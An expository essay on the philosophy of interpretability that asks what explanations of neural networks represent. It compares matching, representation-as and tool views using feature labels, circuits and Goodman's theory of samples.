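# What interpretability explanations represent: copying, selecting and framing a model's features

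## What an interpretability explanation is, and what it is about

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. An input, such as the text of a question, enters as numbers, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces an output, which for a language model is the next word of its answer. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

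A researcher with access to a model can read every weight, replay any input and change any number the model computes along the way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to a physicist being able to measure and move every atom in a system. Such a physicist might still have no idea what the system as a whole was doing. Similarly, researchers can always have an exact copy of the model, but the copy explains nothing. An explanation will be much shorter than the weights and leave out most of the detail, and the difficulty is to say how it must relate to the weights.

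Interpretability explanations are mostly verbal labels for a model's internal parts, diagrams of how those parts interact and, more recently, English descriptions, written by language models, of internal states.

### The vocabulary

The *target model* is the network that an explanation is about. Its *activation* at a layer is the vector, or list of numbers, that the layer produces for a given input. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the model's computation as a recursion in which a(0) is the input x and a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)) for each layer l, up to the output.

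In some layers, each entry of the activation belongs to one artificial neuron, and early researchers tried to interpret the neurons one at a time. This worked less well than they hoped because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model encodes more properties than the layer has dimensions, so the properties have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues still call this a hypothesis, because finding polysemantic neurons does not show that superposition produced them.

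If neurons are the wrong unit, researchers need another, which they call a *feature*. Joshi and colleagues count four uses of the word in the literature: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. They define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and require further evidence to show whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature is a structure in activation space that goes with some concept, predicts the concept's presence, and causally affects how the model behaves with respect to it. A subspace that turns out to mean nothing to anyone is therefore still a feature on the geometric definition, but not on the stricter one.

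Many of the features in recent work come from *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an internal code (Šekrst and Geld 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). The traditional version keeps the code small so that the network cannot simply copy its input. The sparse version is penalized when too many entries of the code are active at once. When trained on a target model's activations, it learns a dictionary of directions d1, d2, d3, and so on. Each activation a is roughly a weighted sum of these directions, a ≈ z1·d1 + z2·d2 + z3·d3 + …, in which nearly all the weights z are zero. A dictionary entry that no one has yet interpreted is called a *latent*. The latents an SAE learns depend partly on the experimenter's choices. Training does not reward latents for being understandable, and Šekrst and Geld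 point out that the procedure would be just as successful by its own measure if every direction were unreadable.

A person or another language model adds the meaning afterwards by looking at the passages on which a latent is most active and writing a *label* that describes what they have in common. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) lists several labels for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One label, "references to individuals named Robert", is specific. Another is "phrases that signify quality, reliability, or suitability", and a nearby latent is labeled "phrases related to product selection and suitability". It would be hard to guess from the labels alone which passages activate one latent and not the other.

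The best-known label is probably "Golden Gate Bridge", for a latent in an SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of work from 2024, the researchers had a second model grade, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated such a latent fitted its label. The paper reports that the bridge latent also appears to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, so the label covers only its strong responses. The paper also acknowledges that its labels may slightly misrepresent what the features do.

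While a label concerns one component, a *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. Barez and colleagues define it as a part of the model's full computational graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. Some researchers look for the smallest circuit that suffices for a whole capability, defined by a dataset of queries, while others trace how features combine to produce the answer to a single prompt. In an example of the second approach that Šekrst and Geld retell, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their diagram showed a "Texas" feature becoming active on the way to the answer "Austin".

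A diagram like that is a conjecture until someone tests it with an *intervention*, a change to the model's internal state made to see what follows. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas feature with a California one, and the model answered "Sacramento". The features belonged to a substitute network that imitates the original, which is one of several reasons to be careful about what such a test establishes. Joshi and colleagues use the term more widely, to include changes to prompts and weights, and write do(v = v′) for setting a quantity v to a new value v′.

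A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) produces English descriptions of a model's internal states. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a few fragments of English, and the second turns that English back into an activation. The two are trained to make the reconstructed activation close to the original. The English replaces the dictionary, so nobody has to label anything afterwards.

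### Two relations that share a name

In the definitions so far, a feature is something inside the model. Researchers also use the word for things outside it, sometimes in the same paper. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In an early paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues use the word for parts of a vision network, writing that its first layers contain features "like edge or curve detectors". Elsewhere they use it for parts of a dog, writing that the network's neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads".

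Williams's remedy is to separate the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*, a distinction philosophers of mind have long used. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The distinction lets us ask separately what a model represents (dogs, or merely fluffy-looking things?) and which internal states represent it (single neurons, or directions spanning many neurons?). In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add that philosophers reserve "representation" for a state whose function is to carry information that drives appropriate behaviour. Machine-learning authors often use the word for any intermediate activation, whether or not it has that function. In the Dallas case, the vehicle is a pattern of activation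 and the content is Texas. The switch to Sacramento is some evidence that the model uses that pattern to represent Texas.

An explanation represents the target model. This relation differs from the model's own representation of the world, and it can fail in different ways. The label "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, is a claim about what a latent represents, not about the bridge. Suppose that a language model has learned the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A circuit diagram in which an "Australia" feature leads to the answer "Sydney" may then be accurate, because the error is the model's. A diagram that runs through "Canberra" would misrepresent the model, even though Canberra is the capital.

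Two kinds of error can occur in this second relation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them as failures of causal faithfulness and failures of semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly identifies an internal variable and that variable's role in producing the output. Semantic faithfulness depends, among other things, on whether the human description of the variable is accurate. An explanation can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. For example, a researcher may predict exactly what happens when she alters a variable but describe only part of what it encodes.

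A separate question is whether a trained network is itself a scientific representation of its subject matter, as a climate model is of the climate. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that such networks represent their targets only in the way highly idealised models do. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that networks with generic architectures do not represent their targets even in that way. Kieval also observes that interpretability methods mostly explain the network's activity and need not explain what the network is about. This is a drawback for someone who wants to learn chemistry from a network, but it does not undermine the explanation of the network itself.

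### Copying, selecting and framing

A toy case shows how an explanation can depart from a copy without becoming arbitrary. Take a single unit inside a model, with two inputs between 0 and 1. The first, x1, measures how far a passage is French text, and the second, x2, how far it is text about wine. The unit computes

h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. To *copy* the unit is to give this formula: two inputs with equal weight, a subtraction, a cut at zero.

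*Selection* is the choice of which parts or properties to mention. Calling the unit a "wine detector" mentions x2 and omits x1. The label is false for English text about wine, where the inputs are (0, 1) and the unit gives 0. But if a researcher tested only French passages, x1 would always be 1, the formula would reduce to h = x2, and the label would pass every test. The researcher chooses what to mention, but whether the label is true, and for which inputs, depends on how the unit behaves. In real language models, researchers have found a direction in activation space that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues warn that this does not make the direction the only structure behind refusal, or a complete account of it.

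*Framing* is the choice of terms, level of detail and contrast used to describe the chosen parts. Three descriptions of a unit can all mention both inputs but frame them differently. "Both are present" presents the unit as a logic gate, "the smaller of the two" as a comparison, and "at least two cues" as a count (output 1 if the inputs add up to 2 or more, otherwise 0).

| Inputs (x1, x2) | The unit | "Both are present" | "The smaller of the two" | "At least two cues" |
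|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | unclear | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.2 | unclear | 0.6 | 0 |

The descriptions agree when each input is 0 or 1. At (0.6, 0.6) the unit gives 0.2, but the comparison predicts 0.6 and the count predicts 0, so both are wrong. "Both are present" makes no prediction here without a rule for how much French counts as French. Such a rule is a *key*: it turns properties of a description into claims about its target, like the scale on a map. The description wrongly predicts 1 if the key sets the threshold at 0.5, and wrongly predicts 0 if the key sets it at 1.

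Describing the unit's output as the smaller of its two inputs is correct whenever either input is exactly 0 or 1. With x2 at 1, for instance, h is just x1. A researcher who varied one input smoothly while holding the other at 0 or 1 would therefore find no error. The description fails only when both inputs are partial, and its error is largest at (0.5, 0.5), where it predicts 0.5 but the unit outputs 0. So the three descriptions frame one mechanism differently and agree on the first tests, but further tests can distinguish them. Whether those further tests matter is less obvious. If the rest of the model only ever supplies zeros and ones, "both are present" makes no false predictions about what the unit will do in practice.

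### Three positions

The disagreement about what explanations represent starts from cases like this one, and there are three main positions in it.

- On the matching view, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend, an explanation is good to the extent that its steps match the steps of the algorithm the model itself runs.
- On the representation-as view, which draws on accounts of scientific models such as the one by Frigg and Nguyen that Kieval discusses, an explanation picks out some aspects of the model and presents them as something, much as a caricature shows a politician as a bulldog, and it is accurate if the claims that its key yields are true of the model.
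- On the tool view, an explanation has to help people predict, control or communicate about the model, a standard that Joshi and colleagues call instrumental adequacy and distinguish from faithfulness to what is really there.

None of the views requires accepting "wine detector" as an account of how the unit treats English text. They disagree about "both are present". Someone who wants an explanation to match the model will call it an abbreviation of the formula, tolerable while the inputs stay at 0 and 1. A defender of representation-as can simply call it accurate, given a key that covers only those inputs. On the tool view, whether it is a good explanation depends on the job, and it would work very well for sorting a bilingual archive with clear-cut entries.

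The three views disagree little about a single unit with a known formula, because anyone can check an explanation against the formula. In a large model, nobody has the formula in terms a person could follow, and the views then rest on different assumptions. The matching view assumes there is a fact about which features the model really uses, but Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, independent of what the researcher wants to explain. All three views rely on interventions, so it matters how much an intervention can show about the mechanism and how many rival explanations would pass the same tests. When an explanation is in English, researchers also have to find out whether the words add a true claim about what a state does or only help a reader identify the state.

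## The view that an explanation should match the model's own algorithm

The best argument for the matching view is that an explanation can predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about how the model works. Suppose someone trains a small network to add hours on a clock face numbered 0 to 11, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. One researcher says the network adds the numbers and subtracts 12 if the total is 12 or more. Her colleague thinks it turns each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour, and adds the angles, so a full turn makes no difference to the result. Both explanations give the right answer for all 144 pairs of hours, so comparing answers alone cannot distinguish them.

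The two explanations differ in their intermediate steps. If the network uses ordinary addition, it computes 14 for 9 + 5 and 2 for 1 + 1, so it should be in different states partway through the two calculations. Under the angle explanation, both sums arrive at 60 degrees. If the activations that determine the answer are the same for both sums, that would be evidence against ordinary addition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation's agreement with the model's outputs *behavioural faithfulness* and its agreement with the model's steps *explanatory faithfulness*. They make explanatory faithfulness the goal of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation. One of their examples of an explanation that may reach this goal is Nanda and colleagues' account of a small network that learned to do wrap-around addition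 using rotations.

The difference hardly matters in practice when there are only 144 inputs, because anyone can check them all. A language model has too many inputs to check, so an explanation fitted only to its behaviour has to leave most of them out or group them together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not rely on such an explanation for unfamiliar inputs when the stakes are high.

### The explanation inside the network

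This view assumes that the network has steps of its own, which an explanation can get right or wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that any network that *generalises*, meaning that it does well on inputs outside its training data, has such steps. To generalise, a network has to exploit regularities in its data, and a regularity is whatever permits a shorter description. For example, a pendulum's equation and starting position can replace a table of its measured positions. A network trained on randomised data may memorise the data but will never generalise, because the data has no regularities. So a network that generalises has acquired some compact structure in training. An idealised explanation of its behaviour in terms of that structure is its *ur-explanation*, from the German prefix meaning "original".

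The ur-explanation consists of computations over learned representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to decide whether a pattern of activation represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the pattern misrepresent. In the clock network, a researcher should be able to read the angle from the activations, disrupt the answers by erasing it, and get the answer 2 to some other sum by pasting in the pattern from 9 + 5.

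Formally, let M be the target model, D a distribution of inputs, and x_i the activations of M at layer i. An explanation E gives its own intermediate state s_i for each layer. E is explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent that s_i closely matches x_i at each layer, for inputs from D. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the range of inputs. The explanation "wine detector" could be faithful over French passages but not over English ones.

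Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic at all.

- It must be *model-level*: about the network alone, not the surrounding system of prompts, tools and sampling rules.
- It must be *ontic*, which means that it mentions only things that exist. They give the example of a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. That story has causal steps but there is no aether.
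- It must be *causal-mechanistic*, running from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but has no steps.
- It must be *falsifiable*, so that its predictions could fail.

Feature labels meet these conditions only moderately well. *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), gives circuits the top rating for being causal-mechanistic and sparse autoencoders a middling one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge a drawback of the model-level condition. If a language model works through tools or with other models, an account of the network alone may not explain what the whole system does.

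### Is there only one explanation to match?

A network could have plenty of internal structure without having a single correct explanation. We can speak of *the* model's own algorithm only if the ur-explanation is unique, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in an appendix that it is. They adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which they take from Hilary Putnam. Our best scientific theories make accurate predictions about new cases. This would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so they are probably roughly true, and the entities they mention are probably real.

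Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning first to the network and then to the researcher's explanation of it. Networks make accurate predictions about new data, which would be miraculous if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. So the representations probably do correspond to something, and the network has a well-defined ur-explanation U. Suppose a researcher's explanation E predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if E did not roughly correspond to U.

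The argument about E is fairly good. Layer-by-layer success is hard to achieve by luck, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak to show it. The argument about the network shares an old problem with the argument in the philosophy of science on which it is modelled. Fresnel's theory that light is a wave in the ether implied that there should be a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, and Arago found the spot even though there is no ether.

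Neither argument supports the claim that ur-explanations are unique. The appendix concludes, "Further, ur-explanations are to be unique", but uniqueness isn't in any of its premises. One true account of a network's success is enough to show that the success isn't a miracle, and two would show this equally well. The argument needs a further premise, something like "only one set of representations could support this much success". The closest the appendix comes is a footnote suggesting that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks improve, because they converge on the true structure of the data. That may be so, but similarity between networks doesn't make the description of each one unique, since two identical networks could both fit the same two descriptions.

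The companion paper opens with a case that casts doubt on the assumption that a model has only one valid explanation. Chughtai and colleagues, and later Stander and colleagues, analysed the same algorithmic task and produced two apparently valid explanations of the same model, with mechanisms that contradict each other. The matching view has an advantage here, because contradictory accounts cannot both match the network. At least one must be mistaken, which gives researchers a reason to keep looking. Jaburi was among those who later worked towards an account that would unify the two.

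Two accounts are harder to deal with when they do not contradict each other, for instance when one is coarser than the other or divides the activations differently, because both might match the model's algorithm. The definition of explanatory faithfulness still applies, since it compares s_i with x_i and does not involve U. We need experiments, rather than an argument about miracles, to find out whether networks have one correct list of features.

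### Why not simply copy the model?

A list of every number the network computes on the way from an input x to its output y passes the layer-by-layer test perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the *straightforward explanation* and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. Its states s_i are the activations x_i, so no explanation could be more faithful under a literal reading of their definition.

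Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not want a trace of the model's matrix multiplications as an explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation of that algorithm. The trace describes the implementation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the algorithm, such as "turn the numbers into angles and add". Since the trace is also faithful to the model, faithfulness cannot be the only standard, and a defender of matching has to say what an explanation may leave out.

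Their companion paper favours a method called compact proofs, which gives one measure of what the trace lacks. The method turns an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some figure. A researcher could establish the clock network's exact accuracy by running all 144 sums, but a large model has far too many inputs for this approach. Someone who understands the mechanism can cover many inputs with one step of reasoning, which makes the proof shorter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report Gross and colleagues' finding that faithful mechanistic explanations lead to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs. Nobody currently knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

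The matching view descends from the *ontic* account of explanation in the philosophy of science, which Wesley Salmon contrasted with epistemic and modal accounts in *Scientific Explanation*. On the ontic account, an explanation is a part of the world, not a statement about it. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, illustrates the difference with the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. We say that Jon, a lecturer, explains the action potential, and we also say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions explains it, but only the ions produce it. Jon might tell his students that black holes in the endoplasmic reticulum are responsible, and they might understand him perfectly and repeat it in the exam. But for Craver, a lecture or an equation conveys explanatory information only if it describes what is in fact responsible.

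This also helps make sense of the slightly odd idea that a network "contains" an explanation. Like a nerve cell, it contains one in the sense that the structure responsible for its behaviour is inside it, not in the sense that it holds text for researchers to transcribe.

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan and Craver turned this into a requirement on models. (Here "model" means the scientist's equations for explaining the brain, whereas in interpretability the model is the thing to explain.) Cao and Yamins quote the requirement in full in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). The variables in the scientist's model must correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. For the clock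 network, something in the activations must correspond to the angle, and changing it must change the answer as the explanation predicts.

The requirement is that each variable in the explanation have a counterpart in the mechanism, but the explanation can leave out much of the mechanism. The requirement therefore doesn't favour copying the mechanism, and Craver has denied that he thinks more detail is always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* record his reply that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists omit details for legitimate pragmatic reasons. He holds that an explanation should include all and only the information relevant to the phenomenon.

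That rule is good, but what counts as relevant depends on the researcher's question. The strength of the angle signal may be irrelevant to why the clock network answers 2 and not 3, but it may fully explain why the network is less confident about some sums than others. Her question does not determine whether the resulting explanation is true.

Some philosophers of neuroscience resist the mapping requirement itself. In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2014) discusses work in computational neuroscience that she thinks poses problems for the requirement, and argues that computational explanation is a distinct kind of explanation. By contrast, Cao and Yamins argue that certain artificial networks are good mechanistic models of the brain "when the right notion of mechanistic mapping is deployed".

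A hand-built circuit can perform the same task as a model without using the same algorithm. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes how Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied the part of an image-recognition network that detects curves. They traced how simple edge filters combine into lines and then into curves, and aimed to build the algorithm they had inferred into a new network. If such a circuit works, the algorithm is good enough to detect curves, but one still has to compare its steps with those of the original network. Similarly, a hand-built circuit could tell the time correctly using ordinary addition even if the model it was meant to copy used another method.

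### A definition of the match

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, try to define exactly what in an explanation must correspond to what in the model. They use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps that preserve them.

They separate a network's wiring from what its parts compute. The wiring is a diagram of boxes joined by wires, and a map written · assigns to each box f the function f that it carries out. An interpretation then consists of two mappings into terms that people understand. One, I_S, explains boxes in the diagram, and the other, I_C, explains functions. The two have to agree:

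I_S(f) = I_C(f) for every box f.

A researcher who explains a box directly must therefore get the same result as if she had first worked out what the box computes and then explained that. This requirement rules out labelling a box by its place in the diagram without checking what it does. It also rules out describing only the network's overall behaviour, which would make both accounts of the clock network the same.

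The condition is still too easy to meet, because "a mathematical function" is a true description of every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that one can rebuild the function of each box from its explanation, to within a tolerance ε. If I*_C is the rule for rebuilding and d measures the distance between two functions, then

d(f, I*_C(I_S(f))) ≤ ε.

Someone who rebuilds the French-wine unit, h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), from the label "wine detector" gets h = x2, which is wrong by 1 for English text about wine. If she rebuilds it from "the smaller of the two inputs" instead, her function is never wrong by more than 0.5. This second explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.5 but fails with a tolerance of 0.1. If d only compares the functions where the inputs are 0 or 1, the second explanation matches the unit exactly.

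Gauderis and colleagues add that matching every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is right if every match is exact, but if any error is tolerated, the errors can build up. For example, if each of ten components in a row can double the error it receives and add 0.01 of its own, the final error can reach about 10.

Gauderis and colleagues also correct the earlier definition, in which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared an explanation with the network layer by layer. Layers may not be the right parts to compare, because some circuits cross several layers and an engineer can often spread the same computation over more or fewer of them. Gauderis and colleagues instead look for the division into parts that gives the shortest description. They call this search *compressive refinement*, which means redrawing the network as simpler parts while keeping its overall function.

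One worked example is a toy classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its colour. Its description uses 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire. Drawn as a single box, the classifier takes 2,096 bits to describe. Drawn with a shared component that feeds both an animal part and a colour part, it takes 1,824. The colour part doesn't need the shared component, and removing the wire between them gives the shortest description, at 1,744 bits, and shows the two jobs as separate.

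But if researchers are allowed to change the network's connections, it becomes less clear that they are still explaining the original network. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge this and order existing methods by how closely each must match the original.

| Method | What has to match the original | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an input | No internal structure | Any difference between mechanisms that compute the same function |
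| Analysis of attention heads, a standard component of language models | The network's own components, unchanged | Functional units that cross components or sit inside one |
| Transcoders, sparse substitutes for single components | The function of each component | Regularities that span several components |
| Attribution graphs, diagrams of how features combine | Only the function of the whole | Which original component does a given job, unless one assumes more |
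| Weight-sparse transformers, trained to have few connections | Nothing | How any existing model works |

Attribution graphs, like the diagram of the Dallas example, are among the most readable explanations so far, but by this reckoning they are far from matching the model component by component.

A short description might also be impossible for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that matter to a network's computation but that people cannot grasp. They call their hope that few or none exist the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. The principle covers any intelligence that has explanatory knowledge implicit in its workings and belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form holds that people can understand most of what matters in how such an intelligence behaves, and the strong form holds that they can understand all of it.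 Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people to take as long as they like, use notes and tools, and learn new concepts along the way.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they give no argument for the principle. They also have not defined the complexity classes, so it is hard to know what would refute it. Yet the research programme depends on it. If even the weak form is false, networks could still have ur-explanations, but nobody would be able to read them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers should then consider doing something else. Gauderis and colleagues build the hope for readable explanations into their bit counts by giving shorter codes to structures that people tend to find readable, such as sparse ones. If no compression succeeds, they take this as a sign that the hope fails for that model, but it might also mean that the search was not good enough.

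### Who chooses the correspondence?

The main objection to the matching view is that explanations and activations are different kinds of thing. The clock network's state might be a list of 128 numbers, while the explanation refers to an angle, such as 60 degrees. To compare them, a researcher has to choose an *alignment map*, a rule that turns such lists into angles, because the network does not come with one.

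The researcher's choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose the network carries copies of the two original numbers along with the angle. A rule could read 9 and 5 off the copies, add them and report 14. Under this rule, the network's state matches the ordinary-addition explanation, even though only the rule computed 14. Gauderis and colleagues note that without a limit on the rule's complexity, a researcher can map any explanation onto any network.

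Defenders of matching mostly accept that an explanation depends partly on researchers' choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers must choose a level of precision and a metric to interpret a network, and that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and linear. For Rabiza, how far down a mechanistic description should go can depend on practical considerations and stakeholders' interests.

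The obvious reply is that once a researcher has fixed the alignment map, the inputs, the metric and the tolerance, she has no further say in whether the explanation matches. For example, the explanation "the smaller of the two" is wrong by 0.5 when both inputs are 0.5. This reply seems right, but it does not deal with the rule that does the adding itself, because a bad explanation does match under that rule.

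A better reply is to count the rule as part of the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues' measure of length has three components: the wiring, the functions of the parts, and the method for interpreting those functions. A complicated rule therefore makes an explanation longer. The ordinary-addition explanation has to include the addition that only the rule performs, and it still has to describe the angles, since they determine the network's answer. An explanation with a plain rule that reads off the angle should be much shorter.

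The number of bits needed for an interpretation depends on what the interpreter already understands. Gauderis and colleagues call this part subjective and concentrate on shortening the rest, and the bit counts in their toy example use an encoding they call naive. So the reply helps against the objection that a match is whatever the researcher wants it to be, because absurd rules take many bits to state on any reasonable count. It helps much less when two sensible rules are about equally long and favour different explanations. A defender of matching then has no good reason to call either explanation the model's own.

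## The view that an explanation represents the model as something

When two sensible rules for reading a network's activations favour different explanations, the representation-as view may let us keep both, whereas a defender of matching has to pick one or keep looking. A road map and a geological map of the same valley can both be accurate, because one presents the valley as a set of routes and the other as layers of rock. Two explanations of a network might be related in the same way. The representation-as view comes largely from the philosophy of art, where it began as an attack on the idea that a faithful picture is a copy.

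### Goodman against copying

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman considers the advice that a painter should make a faithful picture by copying the object just as it is. According to Kortbein's course notes on the book, Goodman objects that the object in front of the painter is a man, a bunch of atoms, a collection of cells, a fiddler and a friend. If all of these are ways the object is, then none of them is *the* way it is, and the painter can't follow the advice without knowing which one to copy.

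Goodman thinks a painter cannot copy even one aspect of a man, such as how he looks from three metres away, in daylight, to an eye with no preconceptions. He thinks no such eye exists. According to the lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, his reason is that we cannot separate what we perceive from how we interpret it. An aspect is already "a version or construal of the object", and the painter arrives at a construal by painting, so he has none to copy beforehand. A sober portrait therefore interprets the sitter as much as a vitriolic caricature does, but in a different way.

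The argument needs some adjustment before it applies to neural networks, because engineers copy networks every day. A network's weights are a file of digits, and any file with the same digits is the same network. Goodman's own theory explains why this is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005) explains that in a notational scheme, each mark belongs to at most one character and it is always possible in principle to tell which, so any "a" can replace any other. Weight files meet this condition but paintings don't, since any small difference in a painted line might matter. An engineer can therefore follow the instruction "copy it just as it is". But a researcher who has to choose what to leave out is in the painter's position. The network is a list of numbers, a set of directions in activation space, a predictor of the next word, and a system that infers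 Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, so telling her to describe it as it is doesn't help her choose.

Even if Goodman is right that a man can be both a fiddler and a bunch of atoms, one of these descriptions may explain more than the other. A defender of matching can claim the same kind of advantage for a description of a network's algorithm, but has to argue for it. It isn't enough to say that the network really is that way, because this is equally true of every correct description.

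Goodman also denies that likeness makes one thing a representation of another. Everything completely resembles itself, yet few things represent themselves. If a portrait of the Duke of Wellington is like him, he is also like the portrait, but he doesn't represent it. Two copies of a weight file are exactly alike, but neither explains the other. So likeness is not sufficient for representation. It isn't necessary either, since a red line on the London Underground map represents the Central line, which is not red.

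According to Goodman, a picture must *denote* its subject, or stand for it as a name stands for its bearer. Denotation alone can't explain the difference between the portrait and the caricature, because both denote the same man. Goodman therefore separates what a picture denotes from what kind of picture it is. A picture of a unicorn denotes nothing, because there are no unicorns, but it is still a "unicorn-picture" and not a griffin-picture. The caricature of a politician as a bulldog is a bulldog-picture that denotes the politician.

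In *Scientific Representation* (2022), Nguyen and Frigg apply the distinction to science. One of their examples is the Chicago police department's use of epidemiological models to fight crime. These models portray epidemics, but the police use them to stand for crime, so they represent crime as an epidemic.

### What a sample shows

People who see a caricature of a politician as a four-legged animal don't conclude that the politician has four legs. Goodman, and later Catherine Elgin, used samples to explain how a representation can have many properties but present only some of them. The swatch of cloth from which a tailor's customer chooses a suit has a colour, a weave, a size and a shape, but it is a sample only of the colour and the weave. Goodman calls this relation *exemplification* and defines it as "possession plus reference". A sample of blue must both be blue and refer to blue, so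 neither the word "blue" in black ink nor a blue chair in the shop is a sample of blue, because the word isn't blue and the chair doesn't refer to the colour.

In *Ways of Worldmaking*, Goodman (1978) describes a customer who ordered upholstery fabric and insisted that it be exactly like the sample. The shop sent her hundreds of pieces the size of the swatch, with the same zigzag edges. Her instruction, like the painter's advice, didn't specify which properties counted.

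The cloth itself doesn't determine which properties it exemplifies. Nguyen and Frigg point out that a paint shop's swatch of royal blue could instead be a sample of a rectangle in a geometry class, or of acid-free paper for a paper merchant. But a context can't give the swatch a property it lacks, so a red swatch doesn't exemplify blue in any shop. This is the simplest case of a selection that depends on people's interests and can still be mistaken.

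Elgin adds that people must be able to learn about the property from the sample, which she calls a "telling instance". A swatch too small to see does not exemplify royal blue in a paint shop, even if a microscope would reveal its colour. This condition gives a reason to reject the complete trace of a network's activations, which was hard to exclude on the matching view. The trace faithfully records every step of whatever algorithm the network runs, but it is not a telling instance of that algorithm because a reader can't learn the algorithm from it.

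### How much depends on the aspect?

Other philosophers have made similar points about aspects, some much stronger than others. Gottlob Frege's is among the mildest. In *On Sense and Reference* (1892), he noted that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet people had to discover that the morning star is the evening star. He concluded that an expression must have a *sense*, which includes a way of presenting the thing, as well as a reference.

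John Searle makes a similar claim about mental states in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). We always think about a thing under some aspects and not others, and Searle calls this the *aspectual shape* of the thought. For example, someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O.

Neither claim casts doubt on Venus. There is one planet, and people can be wrong about it under either name. Similarly, a direction in a model is still one direction if two researchers study it under different names, such as "latent 4,117" and "the Texas feature", without realising that their results bear on each other.

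In *Scientific Representation* (2008), Bas van Fraassen holds that nothing represents anything unless someone uses, makes or takes it "to represent things as thus and so". Ronald Giere similarly says that agents intend to use a model to represent part of the world for some purpose. On this account, a circuit diagram that nobody had made or used for anything would represent nothing. But users don't decide whether a representation is accurate. Hikers may agree that a centimetre on their map stands for a kilometre, but whether the map then puts two villages the right distance apart depends on where the villages are.

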